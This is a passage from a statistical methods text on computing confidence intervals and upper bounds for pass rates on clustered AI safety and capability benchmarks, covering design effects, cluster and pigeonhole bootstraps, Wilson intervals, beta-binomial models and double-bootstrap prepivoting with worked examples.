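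Attempts are random draws from the model's possible outputs, so an evaluator can either keep all five together or redraw them in a second stage. Rewordings, by contrast, are chosen deliberately. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents carry out malicious requests, such as finding someone to make a fake passport. It has 110 base behaviours, ten in each of eleven categories of harm, and presents each in four versions, for a total of 440 tasks. Two versions give full details and two are more open-ended, and one of each pair includes a hint about which tool to use first.

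To make a claim about new malicious requests, an evaluator should resample base behaviours and keep all four versions of each. The design effect is then 1 + 3ρ, so the 440 tasks are equivalent to between 110 independent tasks (if the versions always get the same score) and 440 (if sharing a base behaviour makes no difference). At the invented suite's correlation of 0.38, they are equivalent to about 206. Because the eleven categories were chosen deliberately, the evaluator should resample within each one. A claim about kinds of harm outside these categories would require treating the categories as the clusters, and there are only eleven.

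The hierarchical bootstrap is a poor fit for AgentHarm. Its second stage could draw the detailed task with a hint four times and leave out the other three versions, although anyone repeating the study would write one of each. The versions are part of the design, and they differ in difficulty on purpose. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise attempts to manipulate people, handles a similar design correctly. Its bootstrap draws from 20 families of scenarios and keeps every variant of each family it selects. It also uses the same draws for every model, so models are compared on the same scenarios.

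Templates can turn a few ideas into many items. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions. The researchers wrote 325 templates with slots for labels such as "Muslim" or "72-year-old", then filled the slots to produce 58,492 items, an average of 180 per template. The items come in sets of four that combine two versions of the context with two versions of the question.

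With so many questions per template, even a weak correlation among them greatly widens the margin of error. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard 95% margin for 58,492 independent questions is ±0.3 points. An intraclass correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of about 10 and a margin of ±1.0. Resampling the 325 templates and keeping all the questions from each accounts for this correlation. Redrawing questions within a template would make little sense, because nobody drew them at random. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), an adaptation for Bangladesh, describes its expansion of each template into eight questions as deterministic.

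BBQ usually has at least two templates for each stereotype, to reduce the effect of any one phrasing. A model that associates a group with greed may fail on all the templates for that stereotype. For a claim about stereotypes in general, the stereotype is therefore a better cluster than the template. If each stereotype had exactly two templates, there would be only about 160 clusters.

Templates also vary in size, producing as few as 8 questions or as many as 200, so in a plain average over questions the largest templates count 25 times as much as the smallest. An evaluator can instead average the templates' pass rates, which gives every template equal weight. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, draw the same distinction between an average over individuals and an average over the groups they belong to. More data will not make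 the two averages agree if large groups differ systematically from small ones. Every resample should use the same formula as the reported average. Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2025), in *Adjusted Random Effect Block Bootstraps for Highly Unbalanced Clustered Data*, found very little earlier research on how extreme differences in cluster size affect bootstrap inference, so intervals from such data deserve extra caution.

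Generating questions in batches can justify both stages of the hierarchical bootstrap. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which presents automatically constructed questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, resamples 16 construction batches and then the items within them. A second analysis groups the items by 13 broad topics instead. Repeating the calculation with another grouping is a good precaution when it isn't obvious which feature makes items resemble each other.

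### Prompts crossed with attacks or judges

Safety tests often use a crossed design, in which every prompt is combined with every attack method or the same judges score all the answers. Each item then belongs to more than one cluster, because it shares its prompt with some items and its attack method with others. An unusually effective attack raises the pass rate on many prompts at once, and resampling only the prompts misses the chance variation in which attacks were included.

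For k prompts and c attacks, with one result for each combination, the variance has three parts:

variance of the pass rate = σ_P²/k + σ_A²/c + σ_E²/(kc).

Here σ_P² is the variance between prompts, σ_A² is the variance between attacks, and σ_E² is the remaining variance among individual prompt-attack combinations. Even ten thousand prompts would not reduce σ_A²/c, so a test with five attacks gives little information about a sixth if attacks differ widely.

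The pigeonhole bootstrap, also called a multiway bootstrap, resamples both factors. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes it as resampling the rows of a table, independently resampling the columns, and keeping the results where the sampled rows and columns intersect. If a resample includes prompt 9 twice and attack 1 three times, the result for that pair counts six times. If the pair has several results, each counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains for experiments in which many participants respond to the same words.

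Suppose the ten items per prompt in the invented suite are the same ten attack methods each time. The pigeonhole bootstrap's standard error then depends on which attacks succeeded as well as on the number of passes per prompt. If attack 1 worked on all five prompts that have any passes, and the other seven passes are spread thinly over attacks 2 to 7, the standard error is 6.9 points, compared with 5.5 from resampling prompts alone. If the twelve passes are instead spread as evenly as possible over the ten attacks, it is 6.0 points.

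These figures are slightly too high. In the first case, the three-part formula gives a direct estimate of 6.7. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. The pigeonhole bootstrap can count the leftover variance σ_E² up to three times, though this matters little when prompts and attacks account for most of the variation. Owen and Eckles extend the approach to any number of factors, such as prompts, attacks and judges. With three factors, the bootstrap can count the leftover variance about seven times.

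Ignoring the structure is far worse. Owen's main example is a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which the average rating shares its film with about 56,200 others. A bootstrap that draws individual ratings understates the contribution of differences between films by roughly that factor.

Whether to resample attacks depends on the claim. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran AgentHarm with no attack, with a setting that forces the model to use tools, and with a jailbreak template, a standard text intended to defeat refusals. Because these are three specific conditions, it makes sense to report each one separately and resample only the base behaviours. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks in general would need a larger and more varied collection of attacks, and the bootstrap would have to resample them.

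The same applies to judges. Two language models that score every answer are too few to represent all possible judges, so the evaluator can only report the pass rate according to those two. A dozen human experts are a plausible sample of experts. Simulations by Davezies and colleagues suggest that the pigeonhole bootstrap may work well with as few as five clusters on each side of a two-way design, but they prove it valid only as the number of clusters on each side grows.

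### Suites that nobody drew at random

All of this treats prompts as a random sample, which they rarely are. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the AgentHarm tasks by hand, after finding that language models produced unrealistic ones, and Parrish and colleagues wrote every BBQ template from scratch. Neither team drew prompts from a list of possible ones or used a procedure that gave each a known chance of selection. A critic can therefore object that "the true rate over all prompts" does not refer to anything, and that only the interval for the fixed suite is meaningful.

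The objection is right about how suites are created, but statisticians have long worked with data of this kind. MacKinnon and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In design-based inference, uncertainty comes from drawing a sample from a fixed population, which requires a sampling procedure. In model-based inference, the data are one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently, and the aim is to learn about that process. Here, the process is a team writing prompts to a plan. The same team would have written different prompts on another occasion, and the cluster bootstrap estimates how much the pass rate would have changed.

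Dropping the hypothetical population of prompts also means giving up claims about tasks outside the suite. A developer makes such a claim by citing a 10% pass rate as evidence that a model would usually fail at a dangerous task. The claim assumes that the prompts in the suite resemble others in some larger set, whether or not the developer reports an interval. Switching to the fixed-suite interval would lower the upper bound without making the claim any better supported.

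The critic still deserves a clear statement of what the population is. *Beyond Detection* sets a good example by describing its intervals as reflecting variation across the scenario families its researchers constructed, and by warning against reading them as guarantees about deployment. For most suites, the population is something like "prompts that this team would write to this plan and keep after review". If a team discards prompts that older models passed easily, the population consists of hard prompts, and no resampling scheme can recover the pass rate on the discarded ones.

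Writing prompts by hand can also make the interval wrong for the team's own population. If writers try to make each prompt different from the last, the prompts cover the range of possibilities more evenly than random draws would, and the bootstrap tends to overstate the uncertainty. The bootstrap understates the uncertainty when writers reuse a scenario, because it treats the resulting correlated prompts as independent. An evaluator can check for reuse by reading the prompts, then group any that share a scenario into one cluster before resampling.

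## How far the usual intervals undercover

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can contain the true rate far less than 95% of the time on a small suite. This can happen because the standard error ignores the correlation between items that share a prompt, or because there are too few prompts to estimate that correlation well. It can also happen when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, because the estimates are then skewed. The invented suite has all three problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

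Intervals can also undercover for unrelated reasons. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used early human labels to choose which answers people graded next, and ordinary 95% intervals then covered the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Ignored clustering

A short derivation gives the cost of ignoring a design effect D. Let s be the textbook standard error. The interval contains the true rate whenever the estimate is within 1.96s of it. But the estimate really varies with a standard error of √D × s, so 1.96s is only 1.96/√D true standard errors. If estimates follow a bell curve around the true rate, then

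coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√D) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The same reasoning gives Φ(1.645/√D) for a one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Design effect | Coverage of the 95% interval | Coverage of the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 83% | 88% |
| 4.44 (the invented suite) | 65% | 78% |
| 10 | 46% | 70% |

At the suite's estimated design effect, the textbook interval misses the true rate about one time in three instead of one in twenty. The upper bound is too low 22% of the time.

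Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = textbook SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two items that share a prompt both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

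Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school maths questions, each translated into several languages. The last column below is calculated with the coverage formula, assuming the clustered standard error is correct.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Textbook SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
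|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 93% |

Accounting for clustering triples the standard error on DROP but barely changes it on RACE-H, although both test reading comprehension. Part of the reason is that DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three. The intraclass correlation also differs, at roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. These estimates come from squaring the ratios of clustered to unclustered standard errors and solving the design-effect formula with average cluster sizes. Because the type of test is a poor guide to the correlation, evaluators have to measure it on their own test. MGSM, with ten items per cluster and a correlation near 0.3, is the most like the invented suite.

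Miller's formula gives the suite a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, twice the textbook 2.7. At a pass rate of 10%, each prompt would have one pass if passes were spread evenly. Seven prompts have one fewer than that, three have exactly one, prompt 6 has one more, and prompt 9 has six more. The squared differences add up to 7 + 0 + 1 + 36 = 44, with 36 coming from prompt 9, and the standard error is √44/120.

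### Checking the formula against measured coverage

The coverage formula assumes a bell curve, but its results are close to measured coverage in two cases. Anglin simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true rate of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. An interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true rate about 65% of the time, and the formula gives 66%. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap that drew single texts averaged about 92% coverage, which matches the formula.

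*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured coverage on real model output. Qiu had a small open-weight maths model answer thousands of problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants by changing names and numbers. The study then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. Some tests used 100 different templates, and others took ten problems from each of ten templates. Qiu treated the score on the full pool as the true score and counted how often each interval contained it. The template bootstrap in the last column is a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

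| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage from the formula | Measured coverage, ordinary interval | Measured coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 86% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 68% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 52% | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval has nearly the same width in every row, about 13.5 points from end to end, while the true spread more than triples. With an intraclass correlation of 0.74, the formula is almost exactly right for the two most concentrated designs. It overestimates the spread for the other two because Qiu drew templates without replacement from a limited pool, and a test that uses a large share of that pool varies less than the formula assumes.

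A high correlation within groups does not always cause undercoverage. Qiu sorted the 500 problems of MATH-500, a competition maths benchmark, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test took all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, ordinary intervals contained the true value 58% of the time. Coverage was 99% when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, because the mix, like AgentHarm's categories of harm, then didn't vary between tests.

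### Too few clusters

The template bootstrap accounts for clustering, but its coverage still falls to 85% with ten templates. A clustered standard error comes from the spread between clusters, and a few clusters give only a rough estimate of that spread.

Having few clusters (small k) lowers coverage in two ways. First, the cluster bootstrap and Miller's formula both give, on average, only (k−1)/k of the correct variance, because they measure deviations from the suite's own average instead of the true rate. Second, the standard error varies by chance from one suite to the next, and suites where it is small produce intervals that miss the true rate too often. The standard remedy is to multiply the variance by k/(k−1) and replace 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. Jackknife standard errors, computed by leaving out one cluster at a time, are an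 alternative.

The table below shows how far the usual intervals undercover in the best case, where clusters are equal in size and their pass rates follow a bell curve.

| Clusters | Coverage of ±1.96 clustered standard errors (Miller's formula) | Multiplier needed after correcting the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.71 |
| 6 | 87% | 2.57 |
| 12 | 91% | 2.20 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 60 | 94% | 2.00 |

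None of this affects Miller's benchmarks, which have at least 250 clusters each. For the invented suite, the corrections are modest compared with the effect of clustering itself:

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 2.7 points | 1.645 | 14.5% |
| Miller's clustered standard error | 5.5 points | 1.645 | 19.1% |
| The same, with variance × 12/11 | 5.8 points | 1.645 | 19.5% |
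| The same, with t on 11 degrees of freedom | 5.8 points | 1.796 | 20.4% |

A developer that had promised extra safeguards for any model whose pass rate might exceed 15% would have to add them under every bound except the textbook one.

Qiu's tests used ten templates, even fewer clusters than twelve prompts would provide, with four from one difficulty level and three from each of two others. If the bootstrap resampled templates within each level, the bell-curve calculation gives about 86% coverage, so the small number of clusters can explain almost all of the shortfall.

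When the number of clusters is very small, correcting for clustering can be worse than ignoring it. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, using the published results of 129 AI systems. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it never did, because every resample contained the same 40 tasks and the interval had no width. The ordinary interval contained the true score 83% of the time with one repository. Tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, at about 0.03, so ignoring clustering reduced coverage less than estimating it from one cluster.

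Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating the intraclass correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by √D. The corrected intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on GSM-Symbolic tests that took several problems per template, and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench sets drawn from a few repositories or even one. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. The developer of the invented suite could do the same if older models had attempted it, but the correlation can vary between models. On SWE-bench, it ranged from below 0.01 to above 0.07.

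When the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the method's coverage fell to 85% with twenty templates and 76% with ten. Qiu could not fully separate the causes, but one likely reason is that the small pilot sample gave a very imprecise estimate of the correlation, anywhere from 0 to 0.61. The low coverage is a concern for safety tests because an attacker can usually try more than once.

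### Skew near 0 or 1

Undercoverage can be severe even when items are independent. In Anglin's simulations with 20 independent items and a true rate of 95%, the textbook interval and the percentile bootstrap interval each contained the true rate only 66% of the time. With ten items, coverage was about 40%. By symmetry, coverage is the same for a true rate of 5%.

The textbook standard error shrinks as the estimated rate p approaches 0, so a suite that happens to contain too few passes gives an estimate that is too low and an error bar that is too short. With no passes, the error bar has zero length. Anglin found that most misses by the percentile bootstrap were optimistic, with the whole interval above a high true rate. In a test of dangerous capability, the equivalent error is an upper bound below the true rate.

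The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, breaks the link by using a different standard error for each possible true rate. It contains every rate q for which the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of q, where the standard error is √(q(1−q)/n). Solving for q gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is centred on the pass rate after adding about two passes and two fails to the data. The Agresti-Coull interval is a simpler version that adds those four results and then uses the textbook formula. Neither interval shrinks to zero width when the observed pass rate is 0 or 1.

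*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares these methods on simulated pass-or-fail data with 15 to 100 items. The percentile bootstrap's coverage averaged 82.5% overall and 69.4% with 15 items. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% and never fell below 90.8%. Two refined bootstraps did not improve on the percentile bootstrap. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), which shifts the percentiles to allow for skew, averaged 82.4%. The bootstrap-t, which resamples the estimate's error divided by its standard error, averaged 74.5%. Refining the bootstrap does not always improve coverage on small pass-or-fail datasets, which is a reason to test prepivoting on such data before relying on it.

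The textbook 95% interval can undercover even with 100 independent items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of that size with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, even though most of those rates were far from 0 and 1. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for independent items.

### The Wilson interval with fewer effective items

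For clustered data, Anglin replaces n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, n_eff, reduced to allow for the number of clusters:

n* = n_eff × (1.96/t)²,

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. For the invented suite, this lowers the effective sample size from 27 to 21.4. The resulting 95% interval runs from 2.9% to 29.3%, unlike the interval based on the clustered standard error and t, which runs from −2.7% to 22.7%. The equivalent one-sided upper bound is about 25%, well above the 20.4% in the earlier table. The difference is the allowance for skew.

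Anglin tested this interval and several bootstraps on samples of 5 to 50 people, drawn from an artificial population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person's true rate came from a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Some of the bootstraps were "pseudo-count" versions, which add an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text before resampling, for the same reason that the Agresti-Coull interval adds extra passes and fails.

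With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the results were:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull with the effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull with the effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The Wilson interval with both adjustments also had coverage close to 95%. Anglin drew 1,000 samples per setting, so each figure has a standard error of a little under one percentage point. The three-point gap between the two bootstraps is probably real, but the gap between the two Agresti-Coull versions is less certain. The plain cluster bootstrap, without pseudo-counts, had coverage below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

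Pseudo-counts have little effect when clusters are large. In the invented suite, the imaginary prompt would add two items to the 120 real ones, moving the pass rate from 10.0% to 10.7% and leaving the standard error at 5.5 points. The Wilson interval corrects more because it adds its extra passes and failures to 21 effective items instead of 120 actual ones.

Anglin's simulations are also an easier test for the intervals than the invented suite. Their correlation was about 0.1, compared with 0.38 in the suite, and their individual rates followed a smooth curve with no outliers as extreme as prompt 9. Anglin notes that the nested simulations cover only one level of performance and one correlation.

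### A rare kind of prompt

To see how much an outlier matters, suppose the population contains twelve equally common kinds of prompt, and each kind always gives the number of passes shown in the suite's table. The true rate is then exactly 10%. Each new suite draws twelve prompts at random and has a (11/12)¹², or 35%, chance of including none of prompt 9's kind.

We can calculate each upper bound's coverage exactly by listing the possible suites. Every suite with at least one prompt of the rare kind gives a clustered bound above 10%. About 35% of suites have no such prompt. Their average pass rate is 4.5%, and 81% of them give a clustered bound below 10%, even with the t correction. The clustered bound's total coverage is therefore about 1 − 0.35 × 0.81, or 71%.

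The textbook bound, which ignores clustering, also covers 71% of the time. The clustered bound is much higher for the suite we have because that suite includes prompt 9. In suites without such a prompt, the estimated design effect is close to 1 and both bounds are typically about 8%. The clustered standard error raises the bound mostly in suites where the textbook bound was already high enough.

The adjusted Wilson bound does better, with about 79% coverage, but that is still far below 95%. It would take 35 prompts to bring the chance of missing the rare kind below 5%. This population is an extreme example, and coverage would be higher if pass rates varied more smoothly between prompts. But the problem is realistic for dangerous capabilities, since a model may fail at most scenarios and succeed reliably at a few. A developer with a suite like the one without prompt 9 cannot tell from the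 data that anything is missing.

### A Bayesian model of the clusters

Another approach is to model the differences between prompts directly, as Bowyer and colleagues do with a beta-binomial model. The suite has an overall pass rate θ, each cluster's own rate comes from a beta distribution centred on θ, and each item passes with probability equal to its cluster's rate. A number d controls how similar the clusters' rates are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1+d), so a small d means strong clustering.

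The Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. This prior treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives d an exponential distribution with mean 1. The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed passes under that pair. The middle 95% of the weighted θ values is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and prior are right.

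Bowyer and colleagues compared eight intervals on simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five items each. They drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 datasets for each value. Methods that ignored clustering had poor coverage at every size. The clustered normal interval and the clustered bootstrap also undercovered when there were few clusters. Only the beta-binomial interval had the right coverage at every size.

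The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to have its stated coverage on average in the main experiment, because the simulation drew θ and d from the same prior that the analysis used. For any dataset, the interval contains θ with 95% probability given the data, so its average coverage over all datasets is also 95%. The experiment confirms that the computation works and shows how badly the other methods do, but it can't show how the Bayesian interval performs when its assumptions are wrong.

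In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the same prior for the analysis but generated the data with θ concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, and then with θ fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. Coverage stayed close to ideal in the first three cases and was much the same with the fixed values. This is evidence that the interval does not depend heavily on the prior for the overall rate. But every simulation drew d from the analysis's own prior and each cluster's rate from a beta distribution, so none tested the assumptions about clustering.

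Those assumptions are strong. Under the exponential prior, the median intraclass correlation is 0.59, and about 80% of simulated tests are more strongly clustered than the invented suite. The prior gives a correlation below 0.1 a probability of about one in 8,000. Yet Qiu found typical correlations of about 0.03 on SWE-bench, and Miller's figures imply about 0.1 for RACE-H. When such a test has only a few clusters, the prior could make the interval much wider than necessary and hide a real difference between two models.

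The beta distribution may be a more serious problem for upper bounds. It is a smooth curve with two parameters, so it may fit poorly if pass rates are near 5% for most prompts and near 70% for a few. An evaluator who wants to use the model can test this with little compute by simulating suites from a population with a rare kind of prompt, like the one above, and counting how often the credible interval's upper end is at or above the true rate.

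## Prepivoting a confidence bound step by step

An evaluator who knew the whole population of prompts could simulate thousands of suites, count how often a 95% upper bound lies above the true pass rate, and raise the requested level until 95% of the bounds did. Because the population is unknown, the double bootstrap uses the observed suite in its place. The evaluator treats the observed pass rate as the truth, draws resamples as if they were new suites, computes a bootstrap bound from each, and counts how many bounds reach the observed rate. If only 92% do, the original bound probably undercovers too, and the evaluator should request a level higher than 95%.

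In papers published in 1987 and 1988, Beran developed the theory that explains why the correction works and named the method prepivoting. Wei-Yin Loh's closely related method, published in 1987 under the name calibration, is easier to compute.

### From a root to a pivot

Prepivoting starts with a root, a function of the data and the unknown true rate θ. The simplest root is the amount by which the true rate exceeds the estimate p̂:

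R = θ − p̂.

If we knew how R varies from suite to suite, we could find the value r that R does not exceed in 95% of suites, and p̂ + r would be an exact 95% upper bound. Finding r would be easy if R were a pivot, a root whose distribution does not depend on anything unknown. But for pass rates, the distribution of R depends on the unknown true rate. With 40 independent items, the standard deviation of R is 4.7 percentage points if the true rate is 10%, but only 2.2 points if it is 2%.

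The bootstrap estimates the distribution instead. The observed rate p̂ now plays the part of the true rate, and the rate p* of a resample plays the part of the estimate. The bootstrap distribution function of the root is

H₀(r) = the share of resamples in which p̂ − p* is at most r.

Beran's step is to put the root through this function, which gives a transformed root:

R₁ = H₀(R) = H₀(θ − p̂).

Applying a continuous random variable's own distribution function to it gives a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever its original distribution. If H₀ were the true distribution function of R, then R₁ would be an exact pivot, and the values of θ with R₁ ≤ 0.95 would include the true rate exactly 95% of the time. But H₀ is an estimate, so R₁ is only roughly uniform. The largest θ with R₁ ≤ 0.95 is an ordinary bootstrap upper bound, and its coverage error arises because R₁ is not exactly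 uniform.

R₁ also depends on the data and θ, so it is a root too, and usually closer to a pivot than R. We can therefore bootstrap it in turn:

H₁(u) = the share of resamples in which R₁, recomputed from the resample with p̂ as the true rate, is at most u,

R₂ = H₁(R₁).

The prepivoted bound is the largest θ with R₂ ≤ 0.95. Lee and Young (2003), in *Prepivoting by weighted bootstrap iteration*, write the general rule as Rⱼ₊₁ = Hⱼ(Rⱼ). An analyst can apply it as many times as computing power allows, but each round adds a level of resampling. Analysts usually compute R₂ with a double bootstrap because recomputing R₁ from a resample requires resamples of that resample.

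### How the normal quantile becomes Student's t

We can follow the whole process with algebra when the pass rates of the k prompts come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and unknown standard deviation. Let p̂ be their average and s their sample standard deviation. The bootstrap draws k new rates from a normal distribution with mean p̂ and standard deviation s.

1. The difference p̂ − p* is normal with standard deviation s/√k, so H₀(r) = Φ(r√k/s).
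2. The transformed root is therefore R₁ = Φ(T), where T = (θ − p̂)/(s/√k). Requiring R₁ ≤ 0.95 gives the upper bound p̂ + 1.645 × s/√k, the usual normal bound.
3. T follows Student's t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom, whatever the true mean and standard deviation. The probability that R₁ is at most u is therefore F(Φ⁻¹(u)), where F is the distribution function of that t distribution. R₁ is an exact pivot, but it is not uniform.
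4. The bootstrap population is also normal, so the values of R₁ recomputed from resamples have the same distribution, and H₁(u) = F(Φ⁻¹(u)) with no error at all.
5. It follows that R₂ = H₁(Φ(T)) = F(T), which is exactly uniform. Requiring R₂ ≤ 0.95 gives p̂ + t × s/√k, where t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution.

For twelve prompts, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.796. This is the same correction that raised the invented suite's upper bound from 19.5% to 20.4% in the previous section. A third round would change nothing because R₂ is already uniform.

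William Gosset, who published as "Student", derived the t distribution mathematically in 1908. The double bootstrap reaches the confidence bound based on that distribution by computation. Scholz (1994), in *On Exactness of the Parametric Double Bootstrap*, proved more generally that when an exact pivot of a suitable form exists, a modified double bootstrap gives the exact bound as the number of resamples goes to infinity, even if the analyst knows neither the pivot nor its distribution. Pass rates have no exact pivot, and the twelve rates in the suite are far from normally distributed, so prepivoting can give only an approximate bound for real suites.

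### The same bound by calibration

Calibration keeps the formula for the bound but changes the level that the analyst requests. It is equivalent to prepivoting. To see why, let λ be the level at which H₁(λ) = 0.95. Then R₂ = H₁(R₁) is at most 0.95 exactly when R₁ is at most λ, so the prepivoted bound is the ordinary bootstrap bound at level λ instead of 95%.

Second, H₁(λ) is the coverage of level-λ bounds in the bootstrap world, where p̂ is the true rate. This is because the recomputed R₁ in any resample is at most λ exactly when that resample's level-λ bound is at or above p̂. Prepivoting uses the nominal level at which this coverage is 95%.

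In the normal case, λ is Φ(1.796), or 96.4%. The table gives the level for other numbers of prompts.

| Prompts | Actual coverage of the normal 95% upper bound | Level to request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| 12 | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 94.7% | 95.3% |

Calibrating the level also corrects for other faults in the starting bound. If the normal calculation uses the cluster bootstrap's variance, which is 11/12 of the correct variance, the requested level rises to 97.0% and the final bound is unchanged.

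Loh, in *Calibrating Confidence Coefficients* (1987), proposed two uses for the bootstrap estimate of coverage. An analyst can report it next to the nominal level, as a warning to readers, or can use it to change the level. To avoid trying many levels, Loh suggests a single interpolation. If the target is γ and the estimated coverage is a lower figure c, the level to request is

γ + (1 − γ)(γ − c)/(1 − c).

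With a target of 90% and estimated coverage of 70%, the adjusted level is 96.67%. For the normal case with twelve prompts and a 95% target, the adjusted level is 96.1%, slightly below the correct 96.4%. The resulting bound has 94.7% coverage, so one step removes most of the coverage error.

### The algorithm for a pass rate

The double bootstrap for real data usually starts from the percentile bound. Its root is the share of resampled rates below θ, which plays the role of R₁ above. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method for independent observations. The steps below apply the same procedure to a 95% upper bound on a pass rate, using prompts as the units at both levels, with B outer draws and M inner draws.

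1. Compute the observed pass rate p̂ from the k prompts.
2. Draw k prompts with replacement and keep all the items of each. This is an outer resample. Record its pass rate p*.
3. From the prompts in that outer resample, draw k with replacement, again keeping all their items, and record the pass rate p**. Do this M times.
4. Compute u, the share of the M inner rates that are below p̂.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B outer resamples, each with its own p* and u.
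6. Find the 95th percentile of the B values of u. The level to request, λ, is just above it.
7. Sort the B outer rates p*. The upper bound is their λ quantile.

A bound computed from that outer resample reaches p̂ exactly when its level is above u. A level above 95% of the u values therefore gives a bound that reaches p̂ in 95% of the resamples, which is the coverage we want.

Step 3 draws the inner resamples from the outer resample, not from the original suite. If the outer resample lacks prompt 9, all its inner resamples lack it too, just as an evaluator whose suite lacked that prompt could not recover it by resampling.

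### Three worked examples

A small suite has so few possible pass rates that we can calculate the result exactly, as if B and M were infinite. We start with a simpler suite than the invented one. It has 40 prompts with one item each, and 4 items pass, so the pass rate is again 10%.

The ordinary 95% percentile bound is 17.5%, or 7 passes out of 40. In the bootstrap world, a resample with two or more passes gives a bound of at least 10%, and a resample with one pass or none gives a bound below 10%. The chance of one pass or none is 8.0%, so the estimated coverage is 92.0%. To raise coverage to 95%, the bounds from resamples with one pass must also reach 10%, which requires a level of 98.2%. The 98.2% quantile of the outer rates is 8 passes out of 40, so the prepivoted bound is 20.0%. The one-sided Wilson bound for the same data is 20.5%.

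For the invented suite, the result depends on the resampling unit.

| Data | Unit resampled | Ordinary 95% bound | Estimated coverage | Level to request | Prepivoted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, 1 item each, 4 passes | Prompt | 17.5% | 92% | 98.2% | 20% |
| Invented suite | Item | 15% | 92% | 95.2% | 15% |
| Invented suite | Prompt | 20% | 72% | Above 99.9999% | About 50% |

Prepivoting with single items as the unit does not change the bound. Resampling items one at a time removes the clustering from the bootstrap data, so a method that ignores clustering works well there. The resulting coverage estimate of 92% is too high, since coverage is about 78% at the suite's estimated design effect.

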